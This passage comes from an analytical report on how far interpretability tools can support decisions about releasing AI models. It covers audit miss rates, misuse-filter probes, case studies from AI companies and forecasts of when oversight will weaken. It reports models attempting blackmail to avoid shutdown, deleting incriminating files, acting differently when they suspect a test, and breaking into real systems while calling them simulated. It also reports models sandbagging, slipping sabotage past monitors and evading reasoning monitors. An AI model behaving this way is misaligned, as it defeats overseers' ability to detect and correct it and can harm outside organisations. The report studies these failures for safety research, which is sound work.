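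Ayonrinde and Lindsey have since found that some positions in a text add so much noise that they make the average unreliable. Their newer version mostly discards those positions, so researchers would have to measure its error rate separately.

### Networks with nothing to find

Researchers can study false positives by applying a method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first published in December 2025 and named after the fMRI experiment, turns this into a statistical test. A researcher applies the method to the real network and to a number of randomised copies, B, and counts how many copies, k, give a result at least as good. Then

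p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies do as well as the real network, p is 4/101, or about 4%. Twenty copies are enough for p to fall below the usual 5% threshold, because its lowest possible value is then 1/21, or 4.8%.

The test can overturn a result that looks convincing. In one example, researchers trained probes on each layer of BERT, an older language model, to tell whether a film review was favourable. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. A random network still passes on information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn for itself to use words like "terrible".

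In another test, researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations. The model's representation of the words, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation in location. The trained layers raised this figure slightly, while layers with random weights lowered it to about 38%. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

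The right comparison model depends on what the tool is claimed to detect. To show that a tool detects a hidden motive, researchers need to test it on a fully trained model without that motive, like the comparison model in the Jacobian lens experiment. A tool that can distinguish a trained model from a random one might still report a hidden motive in every trained model.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

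An explanation can pass such tests and still be only one of several that fit. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and *Dead Salmons* gives a small example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. To find out which units produce the output, a researcher tests each explanation by switching off the units it leaves out.

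| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, with A set to 1 | Input 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction if only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction if only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction if both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations are right about ordinary inputs. The researcher can't just choose the simplest one, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple. To decide between the explanations, the researcher has to set each unit separately, as in the last two columns.

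In a large model, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish between competing explanations of its behaviour. Suppose a company finds a circuit that produces a dangerous behaviour and removes it. If a second circuit can produce the same behaviour, the model could continue to behave that way. Testing the model again would reveal this if the behaviour is common, but might not if it appears only in rare situations.

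In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (November 2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues set out what a researcher must establish to infer a mechanism from an observation. They draw on neuroscience, which has faced the same difficulty for decades. They mainly distinguish between information present in a network, information the network uses, the role a component plays, and the way components work together. They also advise researchers to question whether they are studying the right kind of object, such as a neuron or a circuit, and to check which findings hold across different conditions.

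By this standard, the words "reward" and "bias" in the lens show only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers could remove it and see whether the model stops adding chocolate to recipes. Researchers did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a staged scenario where the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. When they removed the activation patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 trials. The patterns therefore affected the model's behaviour, but how they did so is less certain. The model may have stopped recognising the test, or, as the reviewer suggests, the change may only have kept it from writing such words, which would also alter its later reasoning.

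Even when silencing a component changes behaviour, that component may not be needed for the behaviour. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing properly when researchers briefly silence one brain region, but recover if the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing disturbed other regions that the birds need for singing.

### What a clean result is worth

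These tests provide some numbers for assurance use. Let p be the chance that a model has a flaw before anyone examines it, s the method's sensitivity (the share of flawed models it flags), and f the share of sound models it flags by mistake. After a clean result,

remaining risk = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, p was 10% and f was 5%. With those values and s at 15%, the top of the range for the agents with natural language autoencoders, the remaining risk is 0.085/(0.085 + 0.855), or 9.0%. The table gives the remaining risk for other sensitivities, with the same p and f.

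| Sensitivity | Risk after a clean result | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9.0% | 25% |
| 58% (the best tool in AuditBench) | 4.7% | 56% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 69% |

At 15%, a clean result is almost worthless, but an alarm raises the risk from 10% to 25%, which would justify a closer look.

Repeating the audit has limited benefit. If ten audits, each with 15% sensitivity, were independent, at least one would flag a flawed model 80% of the time, but at least one would also flag a sound model 40% of the time. Even if all ten came back clean, there would still be a 3.5% chance that the model was flawed. Real audits of the same model with the same tool also share blind spots, so repeating them would help less than these figures suggest.

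An audit's success rate is only a rough estimate of sensitivity. The 15% figure could be too low, because the agents had to name the underlying motive, while a company might only need to know that something was wrong. But the agents knew that the model had a flaw, and AuditBench allowed ten guesses, both of which made success easier. The 5% false-alarm rate is an assumption, because neither study measured one.

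### Three hundred tests without a miss

A sensitivity of 99% would make a clean result valuable, but it takes many tests to establish. If a method's true sensitivity were exactly 99%, it would detect every flaw in n independent tests with probability 0.99ⁿ. For a perfect record to be good evidence of at least 99% sensitivity, this probability should be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

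The method therefore needs 299 tests without a miss, or 473 with one miss. Supporting a sensitivity of 99.9% would take about 3,000 tests without a miss.

The tests must also be independent, which is harder than producing 300 models. AuditBench has 56 models, but they share 14 flaws and all start from the same Llama model. If a method found the flaw in all 56, and the tests were independent, the result would support a sensitivity of at least about 95%. If each distinct flaw is counted as only one test, that falls to about 81%. Investigating each model 16 times measures the agent's consistency but adds no new flaws.

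Producing more models mainly takes money and computing time, and AI systems already do much of the work, including writing the training documents. Researchers could plausibly reach 300 planted flaws within a year or two if a company or government paid for them. They would need to think more about how to vary the flaws enough and include a similar number of models without planted flaws.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

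Even 300 perfect results would apply only to flaws like the ones in the tests. AuditBench shows that results can depend heavily on how a flaw is planted. Its best tool succeeded in 86.6% of investigations when models had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confession. When models had learned from demonstrations, the gains were modest, and they largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession. If two artificial ways of producing the same flaw give such different results, results for natural flaws could differ from both.

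Planted flaws may be unusually easy to detect by looking inside a model. The Jacobian lens review suggests that training a flaw into a model can make it think constantly about the narrow subject of that training. That would explain why "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the model was multiplying 17 by 23. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training, while the model was learning thousands of other things, might leave a much fainter trace. The lens paper also says that a well-practised bad habit might not appear in the lens at all, just as a skilled typist doesn't think about individual keys.

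The bias could also run the other way. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, whereas a model that picked up a flaw by accident might admit it when asked. But a model that had learned to deceive its developers would not readily confess either, and that case matters most for safety decisions.

Researchers could narrow this gap by collecting flaws that arose on their own and that somebody later confirmed by other means. If companies kept the affected versions of their models, investigators who hadn't been told what the flaws were could test new tools on them. Such a collection would be more realistic than any set of planted flaws, but it would leave out flaws that nobody has found yet.

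## Interpretability in decisions about real models

AI companies use interpretability on their commercial models without waiting for measured miss rates. Anthropic has published the most about this, and its researchers have examined activations before releases and after accidents. In the documented cases, the results added to other evidence, and none appears to have determined a release decision on its own. Interpretability has had its most direct effect in misuse filters, where a probe's output helps determine whether the user receives an answer.

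### Suppressing the recognition of a test

In September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a system card, a document describing the model and how it was tested. One test put the model in 100 invented situations where it had a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting files that would expose its own misconduct. It misbehaved in none of them. But more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only because it suspected a test.

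Researchers therefore looked for patterns in the activations that might carry this suspicion. They chose ten features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and made four more patterns by subtraction. For example, they took the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for "The following is a real scenario". The difference, v, points from real towards fictional. They then repeated the test, changing the activations h at every position in the text to

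h′ = h − cv

where c sets the strength of the change. If c is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense, so the researchers adjusted it by trial and error.

Anthropic reports that suppressing any of the 14 patterns made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it start to misbehave, usually in 5% of situations or fewer and at most in 8–9%. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, which is good evidence that disturbing the model was not enough to cause it.

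The 8–9% figure could be too high or too low. It is the highest of 14 results, so chance has probably exaggerated it. Eight bad responses in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. But suppressing one pattern may leave other signs of a test that still affect the model, which would make the figure too low. The suppression may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one case the model deleted incriminating files without first writing about whether it should, which the researchers found unusual.

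The effect also varied between tests. In 50 situations that invited the model to sabotage research, it mentioned a test every time and never misbehaved. Suppression raised misbehaviour to a few per cent. In a test about financial crimes, the model mentioned tests only 10% of the time, and suppression caused no misbehaviour.

Anthropic would probably have released the model without this experiment. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, was already in public use and misbehaved in about 11% of the original 100 situations without suppression. The problem was also already apparent from what the new model wrote. The experiment showed roughly how large the problem was, which would have mattered more if misbehaviour had risen to 50%. The experiment was mainly an example of finding use, but Anthropic also took the low figures as a sign that the model was "genuinely fairly aligned", which is a mild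 form of assurance use.

### A language fault, and a risk report

Anthropic used interpretability for something closer to ordinary debugging in its work on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Read Claude's Mind to Fix a Production Bug* (2026), researchers used natural language autoencoders to diagnose a fault in the language of the model's output, which the company then fixed. People could see the fault and check the repair by reading the model's answers. Without the autoencoders, engineers might have taken longer to find the cause, but they are unlikely to have made a different decision about the release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the autoencoders in the audit before release, and found signs that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

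The assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 came closer to providing assurance. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary, says the features they found included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic's system card also covers behavioural tests, including tests of whether the model could keep a password secret and whether it deliberately did badly when tested for dangerous abilities.

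Anthropic weighed the evidence in a separate risk report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Anthropic considered how likely the model was to attempt something seriously harmful, and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Part of the argument was that earlier Claude models had been heavily used without showing signs of dangerous hidden goals, so Anthropic's way of developing models probably didn't tend to produce such goals. This reasoning could fail if a model had harmful goals but never acted on them for fear of getting caught. Anthropic thought this very unlikely because its earlier models were not good enough at acting covertly. It was also "further reassured" by the "limited amount" of interpretability work it had done on recent models.

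That is a use of interpretability for assurance, but the company gave this evidence little weight, and the conclusion would almost certainly have been the same without it. That seems right, because agents with natural language autoencoders rarely won the auditing game with a planted motive.

### Four break-ins during cybersecurity tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents, and it found a fourth in August. An outside partner had built the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

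The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this. Later in the year, in a fuller assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

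The strongest evidence against the explanation came from behavioural tests. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of these outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time. The researchers also returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, added clearer signs that the target was real, and let it continue. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet.

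Interpretability researchers then looked for doubts that the model had not written down, using two tools:

- Natural language autoencoders gave some indication that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called it simulated, or 19%. The surrounding text contained no such doubts.
- The template lens compares activations with the average activations that come before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, it detected words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a matched comparison.

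Both results suggest hidden doubt, but neither is strong evidence. The autoencoders' descriptions contain made-up details, so the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often they describe a simulated environment as real. A description may also contain the word "real" only because the model is processing what appears to be a well-known company's payment page. Anthropic called the interpretability results inconclusive on their own and only "weakly suggestive".

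The autoencoders also described the model as making excuses in 103 of the 2,430 follow-up answers in which it denied any harm. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so "building a justification" may simply describe the text.

For another incident, involving an unreleased research model, the researchers had a comparison group. They asked the model whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of those it proceeded anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The autoencoders gave a consistent sign of excuse-making in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Such claims need a comparison like this, but the signal is rare. If the comparison group were only the 15 remaining answers, a tool that gave the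 signal in 4.8% of answers, whether or not the model stopped, would still give none in that group about half the time (0.952¹⁵ ≈ 0.48).

Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Its main conclusions, that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, do not depend on evidence from activations. Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts, not with interpretability tools, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. It tested its newer models by observing their behavior in a similar exercise that it built. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

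The incident does show why companies want evidence from inside a model. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's talk of a simulation misled the monitor as well.

It also shows a limit of audits before release. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 included interpretability analyses, yet its audits did not reveal that the model was capable of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. Interpretability tools can read only the activations a model produces in the situations it is given, so a gap in the behavioural tests is usually a gap in the interpretability evidence too.

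By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. Observed behaviour had therefore changed the official estimate, which no published interpretability result is known to have done.

### Test awareness in Mythos 5.2

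By November Anthropic was measuring test awareness more systematically. In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and another model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activations link the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports scores of 6 or more in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

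Applying one measure to four models improves on the experiments with Sonnet 4.5 because it can reveal a trend. But the score is one AI system's judgment of another's investigation, and nobody has an independent list of the transcripts in which the model really recognised a test. As cheema points out, the system card also gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

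Suppose, for example, that the model misbehaves in 1% of all transcripts, but never in the 43% where awareness of a test affected its choices. Its rate in the other 57% is then about 1.8%. If it would have misbehaved just as often in the 43% without that awareness, its true rate is also about 1.8%. If the awareness prevented misbehaviour in every one of the 43%, the true rate is 44%. Researchers could narrow this range by suppressing the awareness, as they did for Sonnet 4.5, though the result would have the same uncertainties.

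The rise to 43% did not prevent a release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November that the model was available in two forms, one of them for general use. The measurement is still useful because it revealed a weakness in the other evidence, which gives people reason to put less trust in the model's good behaviour during the audit.

### Probes in misuse filters

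Companies rely more directly on probes, which they use to detect dangerous requests and answers. A probe of the simplest kind calculates

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the text and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The constant b shifts the total, and the sigmoid turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Engineers collect examples that people or other AI systems have labelled harmful or harmless, then adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as well as possible.

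Suppose there are only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, and b is −1. The products add up to 1.7, adding b gives 0.7, and the sigmoid of 0.7 is about 0.67. A filter would flag this text if its threshold were 0.5 but not if it were 0.9. As with the polygraph, choosing the threshold means trading misses against false alarms.

Probes need little extra compute because they read activations the model has to compute anyway. For each piece of text, a probe that reads 8,000 activations needs 8,000 multiplications, while a separate classifier with 8 billion weights needs about 8 billion, a million times as many.

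In January 2026 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published figures for Constitutional Classifiers++, a complete filter that combines probes with separate classifiers. A first stage that takes little computation checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a stage that takes more. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of the single large classifier they compared it with, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it, and the researchers concluded that it gave strong protection.

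These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show the error rate of the probes alone. They also don't show what share of harmful exchanges the system misses in real use, since nobody can count the ones that go unnoticed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the following month, it announced six probes for tracking different kinds of cyber misuse.

Google DeepMind's clearest disclosure of practical use also concerns probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, from January 2026, János Kramár, Josh Engels and colleagues tested probes for detecting misuse in hacking. Existing designs worked poorly on texts much longer than those in their training data. New designs handled long texts better, but the probes also needed more varied training examples to cope with other differences from the training data. Combining probes with a language model that judged the harder cases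 gave the best results for the cost. Google used these findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini.

Probes could also detect misconduct by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to get a high score and describes probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result too.

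Interpretability has advanced furthest in practice in misuse filters. If no filter flags an answer, the user receives it, so the company treats a clean result as sufficient assurance for that exchange. This was possible early because people can tell whether an exchange is harmful by reading it, which gives engineers thousands of labelled examples. A wrong decision about one exchange also usually matters much less than releasing a dangerous model. A probe for hidden aims would need examples of models known to have them, and so far those come mostly from auditing games.

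### Goodfire's work at OpenAI

OpenAI discloses less than Anthropic about examining its models' activations before release. Its most specific recent commitment, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), is to have four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Goodfire's researchers will examine the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience and will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work but welcomes the extra help. Outsiders whose main audience is the developer can help it find and repair faults, but they are less well placed to assure anyone else that none remain.

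The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. A company that spends billions on a tool expects it to be useful, but the price is not evidence of the tool's miss rate.

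Apollo's assignment is closer to assurance. It will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The evidence OpenAI has promised Apollo is mainly models, training data, test results and monitoring records, so this kind of assessment could go ahead without any interpretability result.

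### The weight of each result

The table gives the step reached for the particular purpose in each row.

| Case | Type of use | Effect on the decision | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5: behaviour when it doesn't recognise a test | Finding, with some assurance | Gave the problem a rough size; release probably unaffected | 1 |
| Opus 4.6: cause of a language fault | Finding | Probably a quicker repair | 1 |
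| Mythos Preview: absence of hidden goals | Assurance | Minor support for a conclusion that rested on other evidence | 1 |
| 2026 break-ins: unwritten doubts | Finding | None apparent | 1 |
| Mythos 5.2: awareness of tests | Finding | Lowered confidence in the audit; release went ahead | 1, approaching 2 |
| Misuse filters: harmful exchanges | Assurance for one exchange at a time | Helps decide whether the user gets an answer | 4, with step 3 incomplete |
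| Goodfire at OpenAI: faults in training | Finding | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

Most of the work on whole models is at step 1 because one company did it on models whose weights outsiders can't examine. Mythos 5.2 is slightly further along because Anthropic has applied the same measure to several models, though only its own.

### No rule that requires it

No known company policy, law or bill makes a model's release depend on an interpretability result. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, published under its Responsible Scaling Policy, combines many kinds of evidence and sets no score that an interpretability tool must reach. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework proposes monitoring a model's written reasoning for attempts to undermine human control, and treats what to do once that stops working as a research question. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases decisions on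 dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

The laws are even more general. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Regulators could eventually decide that those methods include interpretability, without changing the law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but lets them choose their methods. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar companies from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme, but it would not require a particular interpretability result.

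Governments have encouraged interpretability research more than they have relied on it. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends investing in interpretability. Amodei has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

At this stage, it makes more sense to require companies to disclose their interpretability results than to require a particular result. If a law required a scan that finds no hidden aims, companies could comply by using a tool that misses most of them, and nobody could set a better standard without measuring how often the tools miss. But companies could already publish what each tool indicated before a release and what problems came to light afterwards, and Mythos 5 would have been a useful early case.

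## When oversight will need interpretability

In 2025 Amodei measured interpretability against a single deadline, the arrival of very powerful AI. Three deadlines are more useful, because oversight gets harder in stages. The first comes when other ways of overseeing models start to fail, the second when AI can do most AI research, and the third when AI exceeds human experts at nearly everything. The first has probably arrived. Some forecasters expect the second in 2027, and forecasts for the third differ by more than twenty years.

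### Why written reasoning has been useful

A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers, so on hard problems it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. Its chain of thought therefore often contains reasoning that it depends on, in words that people can read. OpenAI compared monitoring a model's reasoning with monitoring its outputs alone, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and found that monitoring the reasoning was far more effective.

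Overseeing a model by reading its reasoning works only if the model doesn't tailor that reasoning to whoever is reading, and early in 2026 models seemed almost unable to do so. OpenAI's researchers tested whether models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. In one example described by Blockchain News (2026), GPT-5.2 Thinking used the forbidden word "XOR" four more times while expressing alarm at having already used it. The researchers welcomed this lack of control.

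OpenAI's measure of how well a model can control its written reasoning rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, according to Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company describing the change as a "substantial decrease".

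These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text, and it thinks evasion may be possible mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

More encouragingly, the system card reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or less detection. Suppose that in every 10,000 tasks, Sol tries something harmful in 10 and Astra in six, and the monitor misses two attempts by each. Astra would receive half as many flags as Sol, four instead of eight, but the same number of attempts would go undetected.

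Models could write down even less of their reasoning if they do more of it in their activations. Forkast reports that Astra already uses recurrent depth, in which a model runs its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. Experts disagree about whether models that reason entirely in their activations will replace today's models.

Behavioural tests are losing value too, as Anthropic's figure of 43% for test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests.

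### What the UK institute concluded

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how long current oversight is likely to last. It draws on published research and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that emerging methods are "not yet mature enough to compensate for this erosion".

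This is expert judgment, and many of the experts have presumably read the same papers, so it is weaker evidence than 25 independent measurements would be. But it agrees with the results of auditing games, where tools that read activations still miss most planted flaws. AISI also thinks existing methods largely work well on today's systems. The first deadline therefore marks the start of a decline, and September 2026 is a reasonable date for it.

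AISI's analysis also lists interpretable internal representations among the properties that future systems may lose. A company therefore can't assume that activations will stay readable when the written reasoning no longer is.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress towards the second deadline comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve relating this time to a model's chance of success. One way to write such a curve is

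P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the expert's time, β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours. A horizon of 27 hours is therefore a long way from dependably doing three days' work.

Public models now have a time horizon of about 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027 and a working year of 2,000 hours in the autumn of 2028.

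Errors in the horizon estimates would not move these dates much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

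*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports a different problem. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30, so a model's time horizon could increase tenfold in that range without the model becoming much more capable. Longer tasks do get steadily harder, so this casts more doubt on the older part of the trend than on the recent part.

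More seriously, the tasks may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap stayed constant, horizons on real work would lag those on benchmarks by about a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer.

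METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This matters for how much AI can speed up interpretability. AI already does much of the work of planting flaws in test models, but deciding whether those flaws resemble naturally occurring ones is much closer to the task at which the models failed.

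### AI that does the research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to date the second deadline directly. Its milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. AI could do most of the research without being this capable, so the second deadline could come somewhat before the milestone.

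*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its forecasters expect this milestone in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slow development. In August, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did the most to change their minds. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive earlier model, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4%.

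They then extrapolated in several ways. Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them pointed to mid-2028, the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated pointed to late 2027, and a fuller model that included feedback from automation pointed to February 2027 under some assumptions. Several of these methods rely on information about one company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, and METR acknowledges that much of this evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

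The forecast has also moved a lot in a short time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's date for the automation of coding, an earlier milestone, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in August. One new report then moved the forecasters' dates for AI research by about a year. Another could move them to later dates, though both large revisions this year were towards earlier ones.

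AI systems that do research would probably also work on interpretability, which is the main reason to hope that it could mature much faster than earlier methods did. But a company that lets its models do interpretability research has to trust their results, and it wants interpretability partly to find out whether it can trust the models. The company would at least need tools that people had checked before it handed the research over to the models.

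### Better than experts, by 2028 or by 2050

Lifland and colleagues define the third deadline as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives far later dates. Its panel answered in April and May 2026 about a commercially available system that

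- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The panel had to predict when most of its own members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it does happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. The 2050 date is conditional, so on its own it overstates the panel's confidence. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance of the milestone by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), though combining medians this way is rough.

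| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Trend from Kinniment and colleagues | Half of checkable, year-long tasks | Autumn 2028, if the pace holds |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI preferable to the best human researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 |

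The disagreement comes partly from the definitions. The panel's milestone is harder to reach because of its conditions on cost and on every occupation, and getting most panellists to agree could take additional time. But the AI Futures Project requires more skill, since its AI has to beat the best experts, not just good professionals, and it still expects that AI two decades sooner. Its forecasters think automated AI research will quickly produce AI that can do everything else, whereas the panel's dates allow for many slow steps in between.

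The panel also answered six months before METR's assessment, and one of its short-term forecasts soon looked too cautious. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. This is a reason to expect the third deadline to fall before 2050, though not necessarily in 2027, because fast progress in software may not carry over to work whose results are harder to check. A developer that waits for the forecasters to agree risks missing the early dates.

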